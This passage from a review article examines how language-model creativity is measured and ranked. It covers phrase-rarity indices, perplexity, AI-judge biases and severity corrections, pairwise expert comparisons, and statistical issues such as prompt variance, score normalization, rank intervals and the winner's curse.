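A sentence's average uniqueness can depend on which phrase lengths are included. For example, the first seven words of "At the end of the day the kettle forgave nobody" might appear together somewhere on the web, while no run of five or more words that includes any of the last three does. For phrase lengths of five, six and seven, only "kettle", "forgave" and "nobody" would then count as unique, so the uniqueness would be 3/10, or 0.3. For a length of eight it would be 1, because no phrase that long appears on the web. The average would be 0.3 over lengths five to seven and 0.475 over lengths five to eight.

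Lu, Sclar and colleagues searched 900 million web documents for exact matches and, in some tests, close paraphrases. Professional authors and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than language models. The models' scores were much closer together, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Their index may therefore be of little use for ranking models.

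The reference collection also goes out of date. A newer model may repeat phrases from recent pages or private data that the search does not cover, and so appear more original than it is. The team had this problem with GPT-4, so they compared its stories with text from other language models instead.

### Predictability and sentence patterns

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

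perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of a text, the text's perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Fresh metaphors raise perplexity, and some researchers treat a high value as a sign of surprise or originality, but spelling mistakes and nonsensical sentences raise it too.

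Syntactic templates are recurring grammatical patterns. To find them, a program labels every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and looks for repeated sequences of labels. For example, plots written by language models often contain a sentence in which someone's life or journey "takes a turn when" something happens. The more of these patterns a set of texts contains, the less varied its sentence structure is.

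### Formulas that work for stories and fail elsewhere

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether such measures can tell creative work from uncreative work in three fields. For writing, it compared 150 plots by people with 150 by language models. For problem-solving, it compared 573 solutions that put everyday objects to unconventional uses with conventional counterparts written by language models. For research ideas, it compared 513 papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted with 513 that it had rejected, matched for soundness and presentation. Each cell below gives the average for the creative group, then for the uncreative one.

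| Measure | Plots | Problem-solving | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index (higher is more creative) | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity (higher) | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common template (lower) | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| AI judge (higher) | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The Creativity Index separates the two groups only for plots. Perplexity ranks the two groups in the wrong order for plots and problem-solving, and its scores for them overlap heavily in all three fields. Templates rank them in the wrong order for problem-solving. These formulas measure only phrasing, and a new scientific idea can appear in standard academic phrasing.

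Even the result for plots is weaker than it looks. All the creative plots came from people and all the uncreative ones from language models, so a measure that only detected machine-written text would separate them just as well. Lu, Sclar and colleagues had shown that the Creativity Index detects such text well. The gap between people's and models' scores also depends on the phrase lengths included. With one reference collection, people scored 0.48 and models 0.26 for phrases of five words, but 0.87 and 0.78 when scores were averaged over lengths of five to eleven words.

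Lu, Liu and colleagues also tried to measure ideas directly. A language model extracted five core concepts from each text, and a program averaged the embedding distances between them. This did no better, since the creative and uncreative solutions to practical problems both scored 0.402 and rejected papers scored slightly higher than accepted ones.

In the main part of their study, Saakyan and colleagues asked 26 professional writers to read passages by people and by two open models and mark which individual expressions made sense, fitted the context and seemed original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. Expressions with rarer word sequences were more likely to be judged creative, but about 91% of the judgments on the rarest quarter were still negative. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 had a character say blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs",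 which is very rare wording but did not fit its context. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", although its wording is fairly common.

Ranking models by phrase rarity could also reward those that write more expressions that don't fit the context. In the open models' texts, rarer expressions were less likely to fit, whereas in the human texts rarity made no difference.

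*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) is the most direct test of these formulas on recent models. It compares seven automatic measures with ratings from 115 people, who judged stories on 11 qualities. People on a Reddit forum wrote 100 of the stories, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote another 100. Most of the correlations between the measures and the ratings lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity. Perplexity had weak negative correlations with nearly every quality, so readers tended to rate more predictable stories slightly higher.

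There were only 441 human ratings for 200 stories, so the ratings were noisy, and noise pulls correlations toward zero. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole result, because even if two readers' ratings of the same story correlated at only 0.3, a perfect measure would still correlate with their average at about 0.68. The translations may also have affected the result. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read those versions was rating Gemini's wording as well as the author's.

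### How AI judges go wrong

An AI judge assesses meaning, so it can credit a new idea expressed in plain words. In the table above, it separates the creative group from the uncreative one in two of the three fields. But those figures come from the best of several judges and prompts that Lu, Liu and colleagues tried. Even that judge gave consistent results across three runs on the same example only 40% of the time. Asking whether a solution was unconventional, instead of whether it was conventional, reversed about 20% of the verdicts. For research papers, the strongest correlation between any AI judge's scores and the human reviewers' scores was 0.234.

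Besides these random errors, AI judges make several systematic ones.

The simplest difference between judges is severity, the tendency to give low or high scores to everything. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI scoring of student essays, the judges ranged from 30 points above human raters (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below them (Claude Sonnet 4.6) on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On another set of essays, the judges' average scores differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by 1% or less. Correlation with human scores doesn't detect differences in severity, because adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged, so a harsh judge and a lenient one can look equally accurate.

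If one judge scores every model, a constant shift in its scores doesn't change the ranking. A shift can distort the ranking when different judges score different models, or when someone compares a new model's score with older scores from another judge. In the essay audit, the shift also varied with essay quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points higher than the human raters did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. A judge that compresses its scale this way narrows the gaps between the best models, which researchers most want to tell apart.

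Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own writing or, more broadly, writing by language models. Tutone and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as their judge, which had written none of the stories. It still gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, while the human stories averaged 4.90. Human readers gave the AI stories an average of 3.27 and the human stories 3.16, which is not a significant difference. Because all five models tied at 5, the judge's scores could not be used to rank them.

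Judges may also favor length and detail. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated visual designs, cites 2023 work on chatbot answers by Zheng and colleagues for this bias, as well as for self-preference and position bias, which means favoring an answer because of where it appears in a comparison. Evidence for length bias in creative writing is less direct. The creativity scores Llama gave followed its scores for elaboration, or richness of detail, more closely than its scores for any other quality. The creativity scores people gave followed novelty, originality and surprise more closely. A model could therefore score higher by writing longer, more detailed stories without having better ideas.

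When a model judge gives several scores at once, a high score for fluent prose tends to raise the score for originality too. Tutone and colleagues saw this in early tests and switched to a separate prompt for each quality, which required 11 times as many calls.

Different judges also look for different things. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards that earlier research found people use to judge creativity. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast each rated 20 as important, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose 12 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose 11. All six valued novelty, and most ignored social and market context, such as whether a product is fashionable.

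The same six models and three trained human evaluators then rated 1,103 ideas that people had written for workplace and water-saving problems. GPT-4.1 mini's ratings correlated most strongly with the human ratings, at 0.52, while Claude's and Gemini's correlated least, at 0.41. The models with broader standards agreed more closely with the human evaluators, but six models are too few to establish that the broader standards were the reason.

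### Correcting for severity with judge response theory

Judge response theory estimates how severe each judge is and removes the difference from the scores. It adapts a method from exam statistics, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The quality of a creative answer takes the place of ability, and the severity of the judge takes the place of difficulty. Beaty and colleagues used this version:

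P(judge r gives answer p more than k points) = σ(αᵣ × (θₚ − βᵣₖ))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. θₚ is the quality of the answer, and βᵣₖ is the quality at which judge r has a 50% chance of giving more than k points. A lenient judge has low values of β. αᵣ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes better answers from worse ones.

The three judges were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Their severities were 0.04, −0.46 and −0.90, so GPT-4.1 mini was the most lenient. If these were the thresholds for giving at least four points out of five, and α was 1 for every judge, an answer of average quality (θ = 0) would get four or more points 49% of the time from Gemini, 61% from Grok and 71% from GPT-4.1 mini.

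Each answer received scores from two of the three judges. This overlap lets the statistical model distinguish a lenient judge from a good answer. If GPT-4.1 mini gives higher scores than Gemini to the same thousands of answers, the difference must come from the judges, and the statistical model can correct for it. Without this correction, a language model whose answers happened to go to GPT-4.1 mini more often would gain an advantage.

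GPT-4.1 mini was the most lenient of these three judges, yet it agreed best with people in the study by Lyu and colleagues. So researchers should not discard a judge just because it gives high scores.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same mathematics to a single judge. It treats versions of the judge's prompt, such as one with a typo and one that is paraphrased, as separate exam questions. A reliable judge should measure the same quality whichever version it gets.

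For the 83 models in AGC-Bench, the corrected ranking correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from Gemini 3 Flash alone. Gemini's severity shifted every model's scores in much the same way, so correcting for it could hardly change the order. The high correlation suggests that severity did little to distort the ranking, but it is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

The correction cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. If all three added half a point to polished, machine-like prose, the differences between them would stay the same, and the statistical model would count the half point as quality.

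Beaty and colleagues provide some evidence of such a leftover bias. They trained a cheaper judge, AGC-Judge, on the corrected ratings for a one-time cost of $211 and tested it on 718 short stories by people, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Human raters had scored the human and GPT-4 stories almost equally, with averages of 2.93 and 2.94. AGC-Judge gave them 2.47 and 2.98, favoring GPT-4 by 0.51 points. That gap was smaller than the 0.83 points from an earlier GPT judge, but AGC-Judge was still far from neutral, even though its prompt warned about the bias and labeled the source of each story. Some of the preference may also come from Alibaba's Qwen3, the model the team adapted to make AGC-Judge.

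Adding more judges does not solve this either. When Lyu and colleagues averaged the ratings of all six judges, the correlation with human ratings was 0.50, slightly below GPT-4.1 mini's 0.52 on its own. Averaging cancels errors that differ between judges, so the result suggests that the judges shared much of the remaining error.

### A single method for several kinds of task

Most scoring methods suit one kind of task. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a method that scores variety with a formula and task fulfilment with a panel of AI judges, and tests it on practical problems, research ideas and stories.

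The formula is semantic entropy. A model solves a problem in steps, and at each step the researchers sample ten possible continuations. A program groups continuations that mean the same thing and adds up their probabilities, so that each group has a probability P(C):

H = −Σ P(C) × ln P(C), summed over all groups

If all ten continuations express the same idea, the entropy is 0. Three groups with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.03, and ten equally likely ideas give the maximum, 2.30. The most probable continuation is then added to the solution, and the process repeats.

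To score task fulfilment, three AI agents discuss the finished solution, one focusing on the problem, one on the solution and one on the criterion. Each agent retrieves the most relevant earlier comments instead of rereading the whole discussion, which uses 63% fewer tokens than an older method. The table gives the share of criteria met, with the semantic entropy in brackets.

| Model | Practical problems | Research ideas | Stories |
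|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.63 (2.08) | 0.35 (2.07) | 0.33 (2.17) |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 0.52 (2.02) | 0.47 (1.72) | 0.48 (2.19) |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 0.44 (2.08) | 0.51 (1.66) | 0.38 (2.19) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 (2.13) | 0.29 (2.04) | 0.03 (1.89) |

A different model leads on task fulfilment in each column, although every column uses the same scoring method. The method therefore cannot be the only reason rankings change between tasks.

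Semantic entropy is harder to use for ranking models. On practical problems, all 14 models in the full comparison scored between 1.96 and 2.19, close to the maximum. Vicuna 7B, an old and weak model, tied for the highest score while meeting only 22% of the criteria. High entropy means that a model generates many different next steps, but they may all be bad.

The panel's verdicts on practical problems matched the majority vote of five human annotators 84.7% of the time when the agents were GPT-4o, but only 55.3% when they were the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Individual annotators matched the majority 80.0% to 84.7% of the time, a range that is slightly inflated because their own votes counted toward the majority. The human check covered only 50 practical solutions and 50 stories, and no research ideas. Tan and colleagues also warn that the judges may reject an unusual solution as unworkable just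 because it is unfamiliar, which would be a serious flaw in a measure of creativity.

### Professionals choosing between two answers

Psychologists have long checked other measures of creativity against the judgments of human experts. In the consensual assessment technique, which dates from 1982, people who know a field rate the work independently and researchers combine their ratings. Researchers studying language models often ask raters to choose between two answers instead, which is quicker and avoids the problem of one rater's 4 being another's 3.

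The largest such study of marketing ideas comes from Springboards, a company that sells AI tools to advertisers and so has a stake in the subject. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 advertising and marketing professionals made 11,012 comparisons between answers from 16 models. The briefs covered 100 brands and asked for an insight (a surprising observation of under ten words), an idea (a campaign concept of under 50 words) or a wild idea (an unconventional concept that still suited the brand). The professionals did not know which models had written the answers and had no scoring criteria.

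To turn the choices into scores, Bhat and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength θ. The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. This allows a comparison even between models that were rarely paired. If A beats B 60% of the time, the gap in strength between them is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the gap between A and C is 0.81, and A should beat C 69% of the time.

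DeepSeek Chat came first overall with a strength of 0.18, and the lowest-ranked model had −0.27. The gap is 0.45, and e⁻⁰·⁴⁵ is about 0.64, so professionals should prefer the top model's answer to the bottom model's in 1 / 1.64, or 61%, of comparisons. Anyone choosing between models ranked next to each other could reasonably decide on price or speed.

The leading models changed with the type of brief, as the table shows. Its last column gives the range of rank correlations between the professionals' and AI judges' rankings.

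| Brief | Highest-rated models | Agreement with AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Insights | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, DeepSeek Chat | 0.04 to 0.52 |
| Ideas | DeepSeek Chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| Wild ideas | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Chat, GPT-4.5 | 0.27 to 0.63 |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each model appeared in about 460 for each type of brief, so its win rate has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. Most win rates between pairs of models were between 45% and 55%. Preferences also varied by country, as professionals in Australia and the United Kingdom tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while those in the United States preferred OpenAI's o3.

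Choosing between single answers also doesn't show how much a model's answers to the same brief vary. Bhat and colleagues collected ten answers to each brief from every model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were among the most varied, although professionals had ranked it low on ideas.

To test AI judges, Bhat and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the same pairs of answers, using three different prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a split decision counted as a tie, which guards against position bias. The three judges, three prompts and three types of brief gave 27 correlations with the professionals' rankings. Only five exceeded 0.5, roughly the threshold for statistical significance with 16 models. The judges often placed o3 near the top, while the professionals placed it near the middle.

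Bhat and colleagues conclude that AI judges should not rank models for this kind of work. The evidence supports caution, but it partly reflects how closely matched the models were. When the professionals barely distinguish the models, their ranking depends heavily on chance, and even an excellent judge would not reproduce it closely.

### Where experts disagree

The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement. A 50% win rate might mean that all the experts found the two answers equally good, or that half strongly preferred one and half strongly preferred the other.

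Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*. They collected about 15,000 judgments from professional creatives on landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. Language models wrote the code for the pages and apps, but most of the results concern the image and video models that made the rest. The evaluators compared outputs in pairs and rated each for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal.

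Experts agreed more on whether an output followed the prompt than on whether it was appealing. They also tended to agree about technical faults such as illegible text or a broken layout. When the outputs were technically sound, the experts' choices depended more on personal taste.

Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement between evaluators' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they have nothing in common. For landing pages, agreement fell from 0.484 on first concepts to 0.333 on final refinements, by which point all the models produced working pages. For advertising images, it rose from 0.345 to 0.549 because the final stage depended on things evaluators could check, such as typography. As models improve and make fewer plain mistakes, expert rankings of them may therefore become less consistent on tasks where the remaining differences are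 a matter of taste.

The leading model also tended to change from one stage of the work to the next. For landing pages, Claude Opus 4.6 won most often on first concepts, Gemini 3.1 Pro on the more developed mockups, and Claude again on refinements. Hopkins and colleagues write that no model led all three stages in any field, but in their published win rates Gemini's image model leads every stage for brand images.

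The 15,000 judgments came from only 28 evaluators, about five per field, so a few people's tastes could shape a result. The study also comes from Contra, a network of freelance creatives that has a commercial interest in human evaluation because it offers AI companies feedback from its members through Contra Labs' *Creative Human Data* service.

If experts disagree because their tastes differ, averaging their ratings discards information that a user needs. An advertising image that half the experts rate 5 and half rate 1 gets the same average as one that everyone rates 3, yet the first might suit a brand that wants to stand out. Researchers should therefore report the spread of expert ratings on matters of taste and keep those ratings separate from scores on checkable criteria.

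### Checking a cheap score before ranking with it

Most of the tests of formulas and AI judges above measure whether a score can distinguish individual answers. Ranking models relies on averages instead, so a score that is poor at one task can be adequate for the other.

Suppose a judge's random error on one answer is typically one point, and it scores 100 answers from each of two models. The error in each average shrinks to about 0.1 points. If the models truly differ by 0.2 points, the judge will rank them correctly about nine times in ten, even though its scores for single answers are very unreliable. But suppose the judge also scores the weaker model's answers 0.3 points too high because of their style. The weaker model will then usually rank first, and collecting more answers will make this wrong ranking more likely.

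A judge's errors can change the ranking if they differ between models. To check for this, researchers can have professionals rate a sample of answers from every model, subtract those ratings from the judge's, and average the differences for each model. If the judge scores every model 0.4 points above the professionals, the ranking does not change. If it scores most models 0.4 points above them and one model 0.9 points above, the judge's preference gives that model an extra half point relative to the others. The same check works for a formula once its scores are on the same scale as the professionals' ratings.

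## From scores to a ranking

Even with a fair scorer, the models' ranking depends on how researchers prompt them, how many answers they collect and how they combine scores from different tasks, as well as on chance.

### The model, the prompt and chance

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured how much each of these sources contributes. In December 2025, they gave 12 models ten versions of a prompt asking for uses for a plastic bottle. They collected 100 responses to each version from each model, 12,000 in all. An automated scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and they averaged these ratings to score each response.

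One version was a plain request. Five used a known prompting strategy, such as giving an example, naming clichés to avoid, or telling the model "You are the most creative person on the planet". The other four had small changes, such as different wording or added spelling errors.

The team treated each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + chance

The interaction is how much higher or lower a model scores on a particular prompt than the averages predict. xAI's Grok 4.1 averaged 3.72 over all prompts, the "most creative person" prompt averaged 3.89 over all models, and the overall average was 3.62. The predicted score for Grok on that prompt is therefore 3.72 + 3.89 − 3.62 = 3.99. It scored 4.39, so the interaction is +0.40. Chance refers to the differences between responses from the same model to the same prompt.

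| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt accounts for more than a third of the variation in originality, but a prompt that raises every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The prompt effect mainly distorts comparisons between studies that used different prompts. When every model gets the same prompts, only chance and the interaction between model and prompt can reorder the models, and together they account for 23% of the variation.

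Some models are much more sensitive to the prompt than others. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on eight of the ten prompts and second on the other two. Grok 4.1 came first on the "most creative person" prompt but 11th on the one that asked for step-by-step thinking.

The percentages depend on which models and prompts the team chose. Three prompts averaged between 3.81 and 3.89, while the other seven averaged between 3.46 and 3.63. Without the top three, the prompt's share would be much smaller. The model's share would probably shrink too if the study compared only leading models. Chance would matter more if each response contained a single idea, because averaging over a list evens out good and bad ideas. All the figures come from one task with one object.

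Longer ideas tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.35 between length and originality, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the longest ideas. Haase and colleagues therefore fitted a line that predicts originality from length and ranked the models by how far they scored above or below it. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, while the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B rose from sixth to third. If added detail makes an idea more original, however, the correction removes points a model deserved, so a report should show both rankings.

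### How many runs it takes

Haase and colleagues (2025) ran the DAT 100 times on each of 14 models and found that one model's scores can vary widely. Across all the models, individual lists ranged from the bottom 1% of human scores to the top 1%. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model whose lists all beat the average person. Its percentile scores had a standard deviation of 8, compared with 21 for Gemini Pro.

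The uncertainty in a model's average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of runs)

Gemini Pro averaged the 78th percentile and GPT-4.5 the 75th, a gap of 3.4 points before rounding. With 100 runs each, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A gap of that size would need about 210 runs per model to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for calling a difference real. With one run each, the better model would score higher only about 55% of the time.

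More runs do not help if the prompt favors some models. In the same study, the 14 models listed unusual uses for everyday objects under two sets of instructions. One set called for practical, feasible ideas, and the other allowed silly or strange ideas as long as they were creative. Mistral Nemo ranked first with the practical instructions and eighth with the creative ones. GPT-4o rose from 12th to first, and Grok 2 from last to third. Neither ranking is wrong, but the one from the creative instructions is a poor guide for a user who needs practical ideas.

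### Instructions to be creative, and reasoning

Beaty and colleagues compared how two common settings affect scores on AGC-Human, a set of five short writing and idea-generation tasks that they gave to people and models. They told 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective", and switched reasoning on and off in ten others. The scores measured novelty and variety, corrected for length.

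Each reported effect is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of that change across models. Asking for creativity had an effect of 1.40, and reasoning had an effect of 0.34, about a quarter as large. In the first experiment, 99.4% of the answers passed a validity check.

A small gain can produce a large effect on this measure if every model gains about the same amount. The two experiments also used different models. The first had no neutral prompt, so part of the difference could come from "be effective" lowering scores. But the plastic-bottle study found a similar pattern in plain score points. The "most creative person" prompt raised the average by 0.40 over the plain request, while the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B scored 0.12 higher than the ordinary version.

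Even the smaller effect could change a ranking. In the plastic-bottle study, every gap between neighboring models was under 0.1 points except Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.1, so switching on reasoning for only one of two neighbors could reverse their order.

Temperature also changes scores. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, found that multiplying the usual temperature of small open-weight models by 1.5 raised novelty by 11% on average but lowered quality by 15%. Giving every model the same temperature does not guarantee a fair test, because the same value affects each model differently, so Haase and her co-authors used each provider's default settings. Defaults also match what most users get, although the provider can change them.

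Researchers should fix their settings before collecting answers. As with word-association tests, a report should give the exact prompt, the model versions and dates, the temperature and the number of runs. It should also state:

- any system prompt, and any instruction to be creative
- whether the researcher used the provider's default sampling settings
- whether reasoning was on, and at what level of effort
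- how many ideas or words the prompt asked for, and the maximum length of an answer
- whether each run started a new conversation

The limit on answer length is easy to overlook. Beaty and colleagues found that the limits in some older benchmarks cut off recent models' answers, and they had to rerun 16 datasets with higher limits.

### Weights decide close contests

Once a model has scores on several tasks, the researcher has to combine them or leave them separate. KOMBINE counts its three tasks equally, but Schapiro and colleagues could have chosen other weights. Suppose blending has a weight of w, and the other two tasks share the rest equally:

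overall = w × blending + (1 − w) × (association + analogy) / 2

The table recalculates the overall score for the three leading models.

| Weight of blending | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **57.3** | 53.4 | 50.4 |
| 20% | **54.1** | 54.0 | 53.3 |
| 25% | 53.3 | **54.1** | 54.0 |
| 33% (published) | 52.0 | 54.4 | **55.2** |
| 50% | 49.3 | 54.9 | **57.6** |

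Claude Opus 4.6 leads when blending gets less than about 20% of the weight, GPT-6 Astra leads between about 20% and 26%, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads above that. None of the other 32 models leads at any weight.

GPT-6 Astra's lead is fragile, since it never exceeds 0.4 points under this scheme. One more passing blend would add about 0.6 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score at those weights, enough to overtake GPT-6 Astra. The choice between Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer, because it depends on how much the user values blending.

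The weights should depend on the intended use. A company that wants new product concepts might give blending half the total, while a teacher looking for ways to explain one subject through another might care mostly about analogy. Researchers should set the weights before they see the scores, so that they can't pick weights that put a favored model first. If they have no specific use in mind, a table like the one above is more informative than a single ranking.

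An average can also contain weights that nobody chose. AGC-Bench weights its 67 text datasets equally, but 20 of them involve stories or other narratives, so narrative makes up about 30% of the overall score despite being one of six fields. Averaging within each field first, and then across fields, would give each field a sixth of the weight.

### Putting different scales together

Tasks are often scored on different scales. A DAT score is usually around 80, while an AI judge may rate stories from 1 to 5. A plain average of the two would mostly reflect the DAT, because a typical gap between models is several points on the DAT and a fraction of a point on the stories. Researchers usually convert the scores to a common scale first, in one of two ways.

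Min-max normalization sets the lowest score in the pool to 0 and the highest to 1:

x′ = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A z-score gives a model's distance from the average of the pool, in standard deviations:

z = (x − average) / standard deviation

Both methods describe a model relative to the others in the pool, so adding a model can change the order of the existing ones. In this invented example, models A, B and C do two tasks, and the researcher later adds model D, which is very weak on task 1.

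| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average z, without D | Average z, with D | Min-max, without D | Min-max, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 53 | **0.68** | 0.58 | **0.79** | 0.79 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0.57 | **0.94** | 0.75 | **0.92** |
| C | 50 | 43 | −1.26 | −0.69 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| D | 10 | 52 | | −0.82 | | 0.26 |

When D is added, B replaces A in first place, although neither model's scores have changed. D's score of 10 widens the spread of scores on task 1, so A's ten-point lead over B on that task shrinks from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.44. B's seven-point lead on task 2 remains about one standard deviation, so it now outweighs A's lead.

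The AGC-Bench composite is an average of z-scores, and Beaty and colleagues note that it is specific to the models in their pool. The leader, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.80, or about 0.8 standard deviations above the average of the 83 models on a typical dataset. The same answers would earn a lower score in a pool of stronger models.

One remedy is to choose a reference pool, publish its averages and standard deviations, and use them to standardize the scores of every later model. Adding a new model then does not change the order of the earlier ones. Min-max normalization can also use fixed endpoints, such as the score of random answers and the highest possible score.

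The ranking also depends on the type of average. Claude Opus 4.7 leads AGC-Bench by mean z-score, with 0.80 against 0.74 for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 leads by median, with 0.93 against 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks 14th by mean and third by median among the 30 models in the published table. A few very poor results pull down the mean but hardly affect the median, so the mean is better for a user with all kinds of tasks.

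### Confidence intervals for ranks

A confidence interval for a rank gives the range of places that a model could plausibly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build one by testing every pair of models for a significant difference, with a correction for running many tests:

best plausible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

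worst plausible rank = total number of models − number that are significantly worse

If two of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, its rank is between third and sixth. Researchers can also choose to ignore differences too small to matter, for example by treating two models within two percentage points of each other as equally good.

The width of the interval depends on what the researcher treats as one piece of evidence. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt. The models' ranks were clearly distinct when they counted each combination of question and prompt separately, which gave them 570,000 pieces of evidence. When they counted each subject once, they had only 57, and the intervals overlapped so that three models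 could plausibly have been fourth.

The narrow intervals apply only to that fixed set of questions. The wider ones also account for the possibility that other subjects would favor other models, which is usually what readers want to know. The same problem arises with 100 stories for each of five prompts, which give precise averages for those prompts but weak evidence about how the models would rank on others.

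### The bootstrap and the winner's curse

The bootstrap is another way to estimate the uncertainty in a ranking. A program draws 50 prompts at random from a benchmark of 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then ranks the models on that set and repeats the process thousands of times. If a model comes first in 40% of these rankings, its lead is very uncertain.

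The ordinary bootstrap gives less reliable rank intervals when models are equally good, because it treats small chance differences between them as real. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found that bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time without ties, but only 66% of the time with them. Intervals from pairwise tests contained it 98% of the time even with ties.

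Luck also inflates the winner's score. Suppose ten models all have a true score of 70, and each measured score has a standard error of two points. The highest measured score will be about 73 on average, although the winner is no better than the rest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Finishing first in a close field takes some luck as well as ability, so the winner's score will probably fall on new prompts.

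Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks. They used a version of the bootstrap that draws m tasks, fewer than the N in the benchmark. The extra noise in these smaller samples swamps tiny gaps between models, so near-equals change places as they would with new tasks. The correction for first place is:

correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the drawn tasks − its score on all tasks)

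The winner of each draw is the model that comes first. The square root scales the result down because the full benchmark has less noise than the smaller samples.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had 500 tasks and 173 entries when the team examined it. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. Either could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and 13 entries formed a leading group that could not be reliably ranked using the benchmark. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation.

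The corrections were largest on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On one test of instruction following, the winner's score fell by 3.9 points, and 19 of the 81 models were in the leading group. This is a concern for creativity rankings, which often use few prompts. AGC-Bench uses at most 50 items from each dataset, and KOMBINE appears to use about 30 pairs for blending. The inflation in the winner's score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

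Researchers who don't want to run a bootstrap can rank the models on half the prompts and score the winner on the other half. Xu and colleagues used this method to check their correction. On average, the winner's score on the first half was 2.4 points too high before the correction and 0.7 points off after it. But using half as many prompts makes the ranking less certain.

None of the 14 benchmarks was dedicated to creativity, although some measured the quality of open-ended answers. The correction also accounts only for the choice of tasks. It reuses existing answers and judgments, so it does not show how much the ranking would change if the models answered again or the AI judges rescored the answers. Answers in creativity tests vary a great deal, so researchers should resample the answers as well as the prompts.

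### The choice of benchmarks

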